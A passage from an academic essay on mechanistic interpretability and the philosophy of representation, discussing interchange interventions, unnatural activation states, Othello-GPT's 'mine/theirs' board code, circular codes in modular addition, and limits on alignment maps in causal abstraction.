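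These results show that straight-line distance is the wrong relation for predicting how outputs change, but they are weaker evidence that the model calculates with distances along the curve. Wurgaft and colleagues intervened at layer 28 of 32 and grouped the activations by the correct answer, so the model may already have finished the sum. The last few layers could then convert each point into probabilities without comparing it with any other, and neighbouring points would still give similar outputs. The attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, take two states as input and respond to how those states are related.

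### States the network never produces

Any intervention risks putting a network into a state that no ordinary input would produce. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that interchange interventions use only values that the network reaches on actual inputs. Even so, an experimenter who swaps only part of a state may combine values that never occur together.

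Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this for a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all the natural states of some class fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. One state lies at the disc's right-hand edge, (r, 0), and another at the top, (0, r). Combining the first state's first coordinate with the second state's second coordinate gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. They also found unnatural states in practice with three widely used methods, including interchange interventions that use a learned alignment map to locate the part to swap.

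Moving activations outside their normal range does no harm if the difference doesn't affect later layers. For example, if the next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix W, any change v for which Wv = 0 does not affect the result. The danger is that a change may activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs of that kind.

They construct a small circuit with three units whose outputs add up to a score. A positive score means class A, and a score of zero means class B. Each class has two natural states. To turn B into A, they add the average difference between the classes, as in ordinary steering:

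| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second natural A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either natural B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after steering | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after steering | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering appears to work in both cases, but in the first the score comes entirely from unit 3, which is never active for a natural A. When the researchers moved the steered state to the nearest mixture of natural A states, the score fell back to zero. An experimenter who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that, for this input, the steering vector had captured how the circuit recognises A.

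An unnatural state can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the circuit, the steered state still gave A in some contexts. In others, an additional signal changed the answer to a third class, although it would normally have been too weak to do so. Since nobody can test every context, Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report how far their interventions depart from natural states and check the results in a range of contexts.

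A successful intervention shows that the network can respond to a relation in the altered state, but a use-based theory requires evidence that the relation helps produce the network's ordinary successes. If the network gives the predicted answer through processing it never normally uses, the result does not explain those successes. A failed intervention can also mislead, because an unnatural state may disrupt processing that would normally respond to the relation.

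Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by training the alignment map to keep altered states close to natural states with the same intended values. In an artificial test, this cut the distance between the natural and altered distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, while swaps still gave the predicted answer more than 99% of the time. But an altered state that is closer to natural states may still activate a hidden pathway, and they had no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that such a method is hard to develop because nobody knows in advance which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason, so there are no known cases to check the method against.

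This problem affects the experiments on capitals, days and line breaks to different degrees. Merullo and colleagues fixed the output of six blocks at once while the model read meaningless text, so their result depends heavily on states that would not normally occur. Engels and colleagues replaced most of the activation vector with averages, but this had a similar effect to copying in a whole layer from a real question. In the character-counting study, the evidence for the relation comes from the attention heads' weights and their behaviour on ordinary wrapped text, so it does not depend on putting the model in an unusual state.

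## Testing which of several matching targets a network relies on

An experiment can show that a network relies on an internal relation such as "one step on" without showing what that relation matches in the world. The candidates may be different ways of assigning the same months to the network's states, or different domains, such as months and musical notes. Swapping one state for another can distinguish between assignments if the network's outputs already have a meaning, but it cannot distinguish between two domains with the same structure.

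### Patching the network with twelve states

In the network with twelve states, s0 stands for January. Suppose we ask for the month three months after January, but replace s0 with s5 before the operation begins. The operation moves three steps, from s5 to s8, which the decoder turns into "September".

The order of the months allows twelve assignments of months to states, and each makes its own prediction about this swap. Four of them are enough to show the pattern:

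| Month assigned to s0 | Month assigned to s5 | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| January | June | September |
| February | July | October |
| July | December | March |
| December | May | August |

The circle and the operation fit all twelve assignments equally well. But the decoder turns each state into a particular word, so only the assignment that pairs s0 with January predicts the network's answer.

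On a use-based theory, a state stands for whichever month must be in question for the decoder's answer to be right. When the decoder receives s8 it produces "September", which is right only if September is the month in question, so s8 stands for September. This rules out the assignment that gives February to s0. The network's answers alone can't rule it out, because someone could claim that the decoder always names the month before the one it receives. The input stage would then have to make the opposite mistake, putting the network into s5, which would stand for July, when the month is June. The two mistakes would cancel out on every question, so no answer would reveal them.

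One swap may not be enough if there are more candidates. Suppose we also allow assignments that run backwards through the year. If s0 stands for May, s1 for April and so on, then s5 stands for December, and moving three steps on goes back three months, to September again. A four-step move distinguishes the forward assignment, which predicts "October", from the backward one, which predicts "August".

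With notes too, an experimenter has to work out in advance where the candidates disagree. Suppose a decoder produces the names of notes, s0 stands for C, and we want to know whether "one step on" is a semitone or a fifth. Moving three steps from s5 leads to s8, which is G sharp either way, because eight semitones and eight fifths above C are both G sharp. Moving two steps from s5 leads to s7, which is G if the steps are semitones and C sharp if they are fifths.

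### What the output words contribute

The swap picks out June as the content of s5 only because "September" means September. A community could use each month's name for the month after it, so that "June" means July and "September" means October. These people would also find the network reliable, because they would interpret its answer that three months after "June" is "September" as the correct claim that three months after July is October. Every swap would still produce the same words. The experiment shows how the states affect the network's words, but which months those words refer to depends on how people use them.

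Geiger and colleagues make this assumption openly. In one of their examples, a network or a child sees two pairs of items and judges whether both pairs stand in the same relation. The answer is yes if the items match in both pairs or differ in both pairs. A simple algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. Changing the result for the second pair from "same" to "different" flips the final answer. Geiger and colleagues suggest that this intermediate result can mean that two faces have the same expression, but they first assume that the inputs represent faces and that the output represents a yes or a no. They leave aside how inputs and outputs get these contents. If the inputs were musical tones instead, the same algorithm would respond to the same interventions, and the intermediate result would mean that two tones match.

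### Why interventions leave isomorphic domains tied

We can now state the problem for any two isomorphic domains, A and B. Let φ be the function that pairs each item of A with its counterpart in B, and let f assign an item of A to each vehicle. Applying f and then φ assigns an item of B to each vehicle. If V is the relation among the vehicles, and HA and HB are the matching relations in the two domains, then for every pair of vehicles vi and vj,

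V(vi, vj) holds if and only if HA(f(vi), f(vj)) holds, and

HA(f(vi), f(vj)) holds if and only if HB(φ(f(vi)), φ(f(vj))) holds.

So V matches B exactly as well as it matches A. Suppose an experimenter changes the activations so that V holds between different pairs of vehicles. The domains have not changed, so HA still holds for a pair of items in A exactly when HB holds for their counterparts in B. If the altered V fails to match HA for a pair in A, it also fails to match HB for the corresponding pair in B, so the number of errors is the same for both domains after any change to the activations.

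For example, suppose we swap the vectors that the input stage produces for August and September. "One step on" no longer leads from July to August, August to September, or September to October. If we read the states as notes, it no longer leads from F sharp to G, G to G sharp, or G sharp to A. Three of the twelve links fail on either reading.

Shea's evidential test favours the correspondence whose accuracy makes the greatest difference to success. Here the two accuracies always rise and fall together, so the test must give a tie. The result also holds for relations that come in degrees, such as distances, as long as φ preserves them apart from a change of units. More precise tools for altering activations would not break the tie, since the proof covers every possible alteration.

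The proof assumes that both domains stay fixed and that their structures match exactly. It also considers only how accurate each correspondence is, not how the system came to succeed. Relaxing any of these assumptions can break the tie between targets.

### Breaking the tie

An experimenter may be able to change one domain without changing the other. If a government decreed that September comes before August, the network would still give August as the month after July. That answer would now be wrong about the calendar, though nothing in music would have changed. If people who relied on the network then missed their appointments, this would be evidence that its job concerned months. With the rat, an experimenter could change the lighting but not the distances, and see whether the rat's routes were still short.

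Such a change leaves the network's activations and answers unchanged, so the only evidence is whether the answers still count as successes. We therefore need a standard of success that doesn't depend on which target we choose, and Shea's task functions supply one. For instance, if retraining corrected the network whenever it gave an answer from the old calendar, the correction would show which domain its training depended on.

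Real domains also seldom match exactly. Semitones on a piano are all the same size, but months have different lengths. On a circle that represents an ordinary year in days, January would take up 30.6 degrees and February 27.6. Suppose a trained network had this uneven spacing and used it to work out the number of days between dates. Moving the states to even intervals of 30 degrees would make them match the semitones better and the months worse, and the network's answers about days would become less accurate. That would be evidence that the network relies on the match with the months. The test would not work if later processing ignored the uneven spacing, because changing it would not affect the network's success.

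When neither of these methods is available, the history of the system's success may still involve only one domain. If the network's trainers corrected its answers against a calendar, months, rather than notes, help explain why it has its present states. Shea reasons similarly about animals that learn to choose the larger of two collections. Some of their brain states correlate with both the number of items and other features, such as total surface area. Experimenters can make the rewards depend on number, which makes number part of the explanation of what the animal learned.

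This kind of explanation also rules out matches that are by-products. Williams points out that a network's states may correspond to one structure only because that structure resembles another, which explains the network's behaviour more directly. For language models, the statistics of text are an obvious candidate for this other structure.

If all of a single process's successes depended equally on both domains, a use-based theory would imply that the content was indeterminate between the two.

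### Othello-GPT and the colour of the discs

Researchers have had to choose between two matching codes in a network that plays Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the language model Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It learned to predict each move using only the preceding moves, each written as one of 60 tokens. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's top prediction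 was illegal 0.02% of the time on ordinary games.

Rotating the board by 180 degrees, or reflecting it in either diagonal, preserves both the rules and the starting position. An internal copy of the board would therefore fit four assignments of squares equally well if we ignored the inputs and outputs. The move tokens determine which assignment is correct, as the month names do for the decoder, because changing the disc on one square changes which particular moves are legal.

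The colours of the discs were harder to decode. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%, but probes with an extra layer had error rates as low as 1.7%. The researchers then adjusted the activations in small steps until the second kind of probe gave a different colour for one chosen square. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves left out as errors. The average was 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the adjustment. Even on boards that legal play could never produce, the average was 0.06, against 2.59 without the adjustment.

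This showed that the model relied on something the probes could read as black or white. But the results would fit equally well if the model recorded whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). On Black's turn, changing a disc from white to black is the same as changing it from "theirs" to "mine", and on White's turn it is the same as changing it from "mine" to "theirs". So an experimenter who works out a new adjustment for every position gets the same result whichever code the model uses.

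The codes come apart when we carry the same direction in activation space from one player's turn to the other's:

| Meaning of the added direction | Effect when Black moves next | Effect when White moves next |
|---|---|---|
| "This disc is black" | Disc counts as black | Disc counts as black |
| "This disc is mine" | Disc counts as black | Disc counts as white |

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model used "mine" and "theirs" rather than black and white. Linear probes were about 75% accurate for black and white and 99.6% accurate for "mine" and "theirs".

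A small example shows why the choice of labels made such a difference. Suppose one coordinate of the activations is +1 when a disc is "mine" and −1 when it is "theirs". A black disc then gives +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, and a white disc gives the reverse. If both players have the same number of turns, the coordinate averages zero for each colour, so a linear probe for colour cannot use it. A probe with an extra layer can recover the colour by combining the coordinate with whose turn it is. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, suspects that the probes in the original study did this.

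Nanda also trained separate colour probes on Black's turns and White's turns. Each probe worked on the other player's turns if Nanda reversed its answers, and the two probes had learned almost exactly opposite directions. We should expect this from a code that depends on whose turn it is.

To test whether the model used this code, Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine" or "theirs" to the activations at each layer. The predictions then contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the change. Adding a direction for "empty" made the model treat an occupied square as unoccupied, with 0.02 errors on average. The published averages do not separate the two players' turns, but if the method had failed completely on some positions, leaving 2.72 errors in each, those positions could have made up no more than 4% of the total. So as long as the test included a fair share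 of both players' turns, the same direction must have worked for both, even though it stood for opposite colours.

The parts of the model that take the board as input provide further evidence. Nanda found a neuron that responded on Black's turns when one particular square was white and the next square on the diagonal was black, and on White's turns when the colours were reversed. Either way, the player to move could trap the nearer disc by playing on the square at the end of the line, and Nanda's analysis of the neuron's weights suggested that its response also depended on this square being empty. The neuron is therefore a consumer on which "mine" and "theirs" have a constant effect. Some attention heads also alternate between odd and even moves, so that each head always attends to the current player's moves or always to the opponent's.

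This code is useful because the legal moves stay the same if every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player. Success therefore depends on which discs belong to the player about to move, and the model can use one rule for both players. We could still describe a direction as standing for black on one turn and white on the next, and we would judge it correct or incorrect at the same moves. The experiments do rule out the possibility that the same direction stands for black throughout the game.

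An intervention on the board can succeed even if the model does not rely on the board for every prediction. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the model had often computed the legal moves before the layer where the complete board appeared. Changing the board in this part of the game still had the expected effect, with 0.11 errors against 1.99. The researchers suggest that the model has several mechanisms for finding legal moves, including simpler ones that work when few squares are left. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also intervened on a linear code for the board, one layer at a time. It found that the code influenced the next move at certain layers and that the model mainly used the board about halfway through its layers.

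*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the search for the board to larger models. It trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. The models learned very similar features of the board, with an accuracy of up to 99% in a test that did not rely on labels. This agreement makes it less likely that the first result was peculiar to one small network. But it does not establish how later layers use these features, since models could share them and still use them differently.

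The interventions also cannot distinguish a board of discs from another system with the same structure. If 64 people stood in rows and changed their hats according to the rules of Othello, the model's states would match the hats as well as they match the discs. The model's training history gives a reason to exclude the people. The random games it was trained on came from a procedure that followed the rules of Othello, so positions in the game, unlike the hats, help explain which moves the model learned to predict.

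### Fifty-six ways to add on a circle

Modular addition is a task where the possible codes are easy to count. In addition modulo 113, we add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the result is too large, so 100 + 20 gives 7. We can place the numbers in order around a circle and add them by adding their angles. But we can also place them 14 positions apart, going round the circle as often as necessary. The number a then has the angle

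2π × 14 × a / 113.

Adding the angles for two numbers still gives the angle for their sum with any spacing k from 1 to 112, and because 113 is prime, each spacing gives every number its own position. Spacings of k and 113 − k produce mirror images, so there are 56 distinct circles. Researchers call k a frequency because the angle goes round the circle k times as the number a goes from 0 to 113.

Choosing a spacing resembles choosing whether to arrange the twelve notes on a circle by semitones or by fifths. If consecutive numbers are placed 14 positions apart on a circle of 113, numbers in neighbouring positions differ by 8, but the answers to the sums stay the same.

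In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on 30% of all possible sums. It soon got all the training examples right but became accurate on new sums only much later, a delay known as grokking. The researchers then worked out how it did the addition. Six of the 56 frequencies were prominent in the vectors for the input numbers, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

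For each of these frequencies, the network represents the two inputs by the sines and cosines of their angles. It combines them by a standard rule of trigonometry,

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

together with the corresponding rule for sines. If w is 2πk/113, this gives the cosine and sine of w(a + b). The network then scores each possible answer c by adding up cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies, with a weight for each. Every cosine has its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum.

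A single frequency would identify the right answer, but only by a narrow margin. With frequency 14 alone, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, because the two are neighbours on that frequency's circle. The other frequencies place them further apart, so if all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the one that is 8 too high scores only about 1.4.

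Ablations confirmed that the network depended on these circles. When the researchers removed the five key frequencies, its performance fell to chance. Removing the other frequencies slightly improved it. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and replacing the scores with this sum reduced the error on new addition problems. All 56 circles preserve addition, so we could not have worked out from the rules of arithmetic alone which ones the network used.

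The experiments do not rule out a different set of candidates. If we double every number in a correct sum, the sum is still correct, so 5 + 3 = 8 becomes 10 + 6 = 16. Multiplying by any number from 1 to 112, and subtracting 113 as often as necessary, relabels the numbers but leaves the complete addition table the same. The network receives every number as a separate symbol, with nothing to show which symbols stand for neighbouring numbers. We could therefore read its symbol "5" as ten, its symbol "3" as six and so on, and every correct answer would remain correct.

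An interchange intervention cannot exclude the doubled reading, on which each symbol stands for twice its usual number. If we ask for 5 + 3 and replace the state for "5" with the state for "7", the answer becomes "10". That answer is correct on both readings, since seven plus three is ten and fourteen plus six is twenty, which the doubled reading also writes as "10". All 112 readings predict the same output symbol if we apply each one to both inputs and outputs. The symbol "5" means five because people use it that way, just as they use "September" for a particular month.

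Two of the ways to break a tie are unavailable here, because nobody can change what seven plus three equals and the readings match one another perfectly. We have to ask what people did with the network's answers or what its designers intended. For example, if someone used the network to keep track of 113 numbered boxes, only one reading of its answers would lead to the right box.

The relabellings also help to explain why the frequencies this network used are not special. Multiplying every number by the right amount turns any one frequency into any other, so no frequency fits the complete addition table better than another. Chance differences in the starting weights, or in which sums the network sees, can determine which frequencies it uses. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, note that Chughtai and colleagues found that what networks learned in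 related tasks varied from one training run to the next.

Sager and colleagues returned to the problem in November 2026, training networks on addition modulo 31 with several methods. Every method that led to grokking produced the same kind of calculation with angles, but the number of neurons involved varied widely. A standard method concentrated the calculation in the equivalent of 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. When they made the learning signal equally strong for every neuron, the number rose to 254 and accuracy on new sums fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

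These networks differ in their vehicles but rely on the same kind of correspondence. A researcher who described their content by listing the neurons involved would mistakenly infer that their contents differ. The difference in vehicles still matters for experiments. Sager and colleagues found that the more widely spread calculation survived the deletion of neurons better, so an experimenter who deleted a few neurons might wrongly conclude that the network was not using it.

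### Programs with alternative meanings

A flexible probe could compute any of the other 51 circular codes from the five that the addition network uses, by identifying the number and then calculating the angle. Successful decoding may therefore reflect the probe's calculations as much as the network's. One way to separate their contributions is to change what the probe has to read. Suppose a language model learns from programs that steer a robot around a grid, and its training text includes the situation before and after each program but not the steps in between. A researcher then trains probes to read the robot's intermediate positions from the model's activations.

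If the probes succeed, the model may have tracked the robot's position, or it may only have recorded the commands, with the probes computing the position from them. To tell which, a researcher can give the commands different meanings, so that the same programs take the robot through different positions, and train new probes to predict those positions from the same activations. If the probes were computing positions from recorded commands, the new probes should learn the new meanings about as easily as the original ones, as long as the new meanings are no more complicated. If the new probes do clearly worse, the model has probably at least partly interpreted the programs using the original meanings.

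This comparison is better evidence of what a probe can decode than of what the model uses, because the researcher changes the probes' labels but not the model's activations. The method also works poorly when an alternative meaning is just a relabelling of the original. For example, on an empty grid without edges, swapping "turn left" and "turn right" mirrors every route. A linear probe that can read the original position can then read the mirrored one equally well by reversing one coordinate.

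To test for use, an experimenter would change the position encoded in the activations and see which command the model produces next. Suppose the robot has to reach a marker, and the experimenter alters the activations so that they place the marker to the robot's left instead of straight ahead. If the model relies on the original meanings, it should now produce "turn left". If it relies on meanings that exchange the two turns, it should produce "turn right".

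## Limits on how activations may be mapped to variables

To change a robot's position or a disc's colour inside a network, an experimenter must first decide which changes in the activations count as changing that variable. This was easy in the twelve-state network, where each month had its own state. Real networks spread many pieces of information over the same neurons, so researchers use an alignment map, a function that translates activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm. They usually search for a map that makes their interventions succeed. If any map is allowed, a successful one exists for almost any algorithm, even if the network doesn't use the structure the algorithm describes.

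### When a network implements an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a theory of what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm. It treats both as causal models, which are sets of variables with rules that compute the value of each variable from the values of others. A translation τ turns the network's state into values for the algorithm's variables, and a second function ω pairs each permitted intervention i on the network with an intervention ω(i) on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every permitted i,

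τ(result of running the network under i) = result of running the algorithm under ω(i).

We can run the altered network and then map its activations to the algorithm's variables, or we can map the alteration to a change in those variables and then run the algorithm. Both procedures must give the variables the same values.

Geiger and colleagues apply this to their algorithm for judging whether two pairs of items stand in the same relation, where the relation is either "same" or "different". B1 is the relation within the first pair and B2 the relation within the second, and the algorithm answers "yes" if they agree. Geiger and colleagues also construct a small network in which two units together correspond to B1. One unit subtracts the second item's number from the first's, the other does the reverse, and both replace negative results with zero. The two units are equal only when the items match,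 so the translation maps equal values to "same".

This translation assigns B1 and B2 to separate groups of units, which the general definition does not require. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not establish where in the network each variable is represented.

### A circuit with no result for the second pair

Geiger and colleagues' second circuit shows how much a translation from activations to variables can supply. Its two intermediate variables are D1 and D2. D1 records whether the first pair matches, but nothing later depends on it. D2 compares all four items at once, and the output copies D2. No variable records whether the second pair matches.

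We can still translate this circuit into the first one. We set B1 equal to D1, and we set B2 to "same" if D1 is "same" and D2 is "yes", or if D1 is "different" and D2 is "no". Otherwise, we set B2 to "different".

| First pair (B1) | Second pair (B2) | D1 | D2 and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | same | yes |
| different | same | different | no |
| same | different | same | no |
| different | different | different | yes |

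Suppose both pairs match, and we change B1 to "different" without changing B2. The original algorithm would then output "no". In the second circuit, the translation takes us from the first row to the second, so we have to change D1 to "different" and D2 to "no". The circuit also outputs "no", but only because we wrote that answer into D2, since changing D1 alone would have had no effect.

Geiger and colleagues accept that the second circuit implements the first in a minimal sense, since the translation lets us control the second circuit in the first's terms. But they doubt that we should use the first algorithm to explain the success of someone who solved the task with the second circuit. A use-based theory supports this doubt, because the second circuit's success does not depend on any separate result for the second pair.

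### Learning a rotation

Geiger and colleagues report that an earlier search for the first algorithm in a trained network failed to match B1 and B2 to separate groups of neurons. They found the variables only after rotating a layer's activation space so that each new axis combined many neurons. They used a method called distributed alignment search to learn the rotation.

The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer and the number of new axes for each variable. The search then performs interchange interventions on those axes, replacing the coordinates from one input (the base) with those from another (the source) and rotating the result back. If a variable has one axis, with direction v and length 1, the base activations h_base become

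h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v.

The algorithm determines what answer the swap should produce. Training adjusts the rotation, but not the network, to make that answer more likely. A high success rate on new inputs shows that the chosen axes control the output as the algorithm requires. It is weaker evidence that the network normally uses them this way, because training rewards only the output.

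### Any network, any algorithm

In place of a rotation, a researcher could allow any function that pairs activation vectors one to one with new vectors. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this makes the test trivial, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Every layer has a different state for each input.
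- At every layer, some state would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Any algorithm for the task is then an abstraction of the network, as long as the interventions use only values that inputs can produce. This result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Because each state identifies its input, a map can in effect look up the inputs behind a swap and compute the algorithm's answer. It can then select a state that makes the network output that answer, much as we wrote "no" into D2.

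The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained increasingly powerful maps, first on a small network that performed the "same or different" task. With rotations as the maps, the success rate for the two-comparison algorithm dropped substantially in the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer represented the separate comparisons there. With a reversible neural network as the map, the success rate was nearly perfect in every layer. The most powerful map had a success rate of over 80% even when the network being studied had random weights.

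They also tested Pythia language models on sentences about two people, such as Juana and Kristi, that end with "Kristi gave it to". The correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm first determines the order in which the names recur and then uses that order to choose one. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the researchers could still align the algorithm with them. In models with random weights, swapping activations always gave the predicted answer. A larger model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most powerful map aligned the algorithm with it almost perfectly throughout training.

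Some maps failed. In the "same or different" network, an algorithm that copied the first item into an intermediate variable stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that even their most powerful map was too small for this algorithm. In the language task, a map trained on some names did not work on others.

Newman's problem arises again in these results, because an unrestricted map gives us as much freedom as an unrestricted choice of relation. Intervening on the network does not remove this freedom if the map can compute the required result and write it into the network. Passing the test therefore cannot identify the structure a network uses unless something restricts the maps.

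### Restricting the maps to linear ones

Researchers usually allow only linear maps, which include rotations. This rules out the contrived translation of the second circuit. If we plot that circuit's four states as the corners of a square, with D1 on one axis and D2 on the other, B2 is "same" at two opposite corners and "different" at the other two. No straight line separates these pairs, so no linear map can give B2 its own axis. In the experiments on names, linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model, and their alignment improved roughly as the model's performance did. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps.

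A linear map can still isolate a curved structure, such as a circle of months, by swapping the whole plane that contains it. It fails when no flat part of the space isolates the variable. Geiger and colleagues give the example of small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks represented each symbol as a vector whose direction depended on the symbol and whose order of magnitude depended on its position in the sequence. If a symbol occurred twice, both vectors lay on the same line, so a linear map could not swap one without the other.

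Linear maps can also find variables that the network does not use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, asked whether changing a subject from "man" to "woman" in Pythia-1b could change the verb from singular to plural. English has no such rule, but they found a map that produced the effect. One direction in the activations distinguished the subjects by gender, another influenced the verb, and the map linked the two. The map was a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates. Rotations alone worked less well, although the paper proves that they can create the same kind of link under stricter conditions.

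A spurious variable can seem plausible, unlike a rule connecting gender with plural verbs, which a researcher would dismiss. In 27 + 64 = 91, the units carry a one to the tens, while in 18 + 11 = 29 they don't. If Llama-3.1-8B has a variable for carrying, replacing its value in the first sum with its value in the second should change the answer from 91 to 81. The same kind of map made such swaps work. But after the researchers removed the two dimensions the map used, the model still answered 98.8% of sums correctly, compared with 99.1% before. Removing random pairs of dimensions left accuracy at 99.12% on average. The researchers could also take the direction that distinguished sums with a carry from those without and link it to changes other than ten. Models sometimes compensate for missing parts, so the small drop does not prove that the model ignores these dimensions, but it is strong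 evidence against reading them as the carry variable.

### Pathways that are normally inactive

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had raised a related objection to distributed alignment search. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero.

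Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), so the output becomes 5. Swapping along a direction that combines the first two units equally also gives 5, because the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The disconnected first unit has different values for the two inputs, and the swap carries that difference over to the dormant second unit.

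They looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on a task like the one with Juana and Kristi. Distributed alignment search found one direction inside a feedforward block that earlier work had judged unimportant for the task. It found another in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. The table gives the fall in the model's preference for the correct name, where more than 100% means that it came to prefer the wrong name on average:

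| What the researchers copied from the source | Feedforward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its causally connected part alone | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation vector | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, a part is "connected" if the attention heads that choose the name can read it. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the direction in the residual stream was genuine, but that the one in the feedforward block worked mainly by activating a dormant pathway.

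In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) denied that this was an illusion. They argued that ordinary activations vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation may have a disconnected part too. They also noted that swapping the direction in the feedforward block changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they took to mean that the search had found nothing there. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such a small effect still matters, because several components may each contribute part of a signal.

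Wu and colleagues also argued that the test would reject the third unit of the copying network, which everyone regards as genuine. They calculated that removing the unit's disconnected part leaves only a fifth of the effect, so the output is 1.8 instead of 5. However, their calculation uses a shortened direction. Restoring it to length 1, as the formula for a swap requires, returns the output to 5. Doing the same for the misleading direction also gives 5, because this network's output depends on only one combination of its units. The example therefore cannot show whether the test is too strict. The GPT-2 results are more informative because the test accepted one direction there and gave evidence against the other.

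A more recent proof in *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) helps explain why a learned direction can have a larger effect than the whole vector. If we split a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of swapping the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the feedforward block, that opposite effect would have to be about 55 percentage points. Makelov and colleagues had considered whether two real signals normally cancel out, but thought this unlikely in so many blocks.

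When Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a film review, copying one learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace much of this excess to how the search is trained. Across fourteen models, most of it disappeared when they trained the direction to match the whole state's effect instead of making the new answer as likely as possible. A large effect is therefore not evidence that the search has found what the network normally uses.

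### Restrictions other than linearity

Geiger and colleagues prefer to judge a map by whether it helps predict behaviour on new inputs. Suppose a child has solved the "same or different" task with shapes and faces, and now sees arrows. If the child computes a separate result for the second pair, they only need to learn to tell whether two arrows match, because the rest of the procedure can stay the same. The second circuit does not represent that result separately. Geiger and colleagues also cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task.

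This requirement excludes maps that memorise their training examples, like the one that failed on new names. But someone has to decide which new inputs belong to the task, and a structure that a network uses only on a narrow range of inputs could fail the requirement. Generalisation also does not rule out dormant pathways. When Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on new names, objects, places and sentence patterns, the direction in the feedforward block still had its effect.

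Another option is to accept a map only if an independent theory of content assigns the variable's content to the activations. On Shea's theory, a network with random weights that has never been trained, selected or put to use has no task functions, so its states represent nothing, however well a map performs. The small Pythia models that never learned to choose the right name have no success at that task for a representation to explain. But applying the theory to networks that do succeed requires knowing which internal relations later processing responds to, and the intervention was supposed to reveal that. A theory that didn't depend on use would avoid this circularity, but would lose the connection between content and success.

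Shea requires the internal relation to exist independently of how later processing reacts to it, and this requirement can also restrict how activations are mapped to variables. A map may then pick out distances, angles or magnitudes the activations already have, but may not define a relation by the answers the algorithm needs. This excludes the maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem but allows the non-linear code Csordás and colleagues found.

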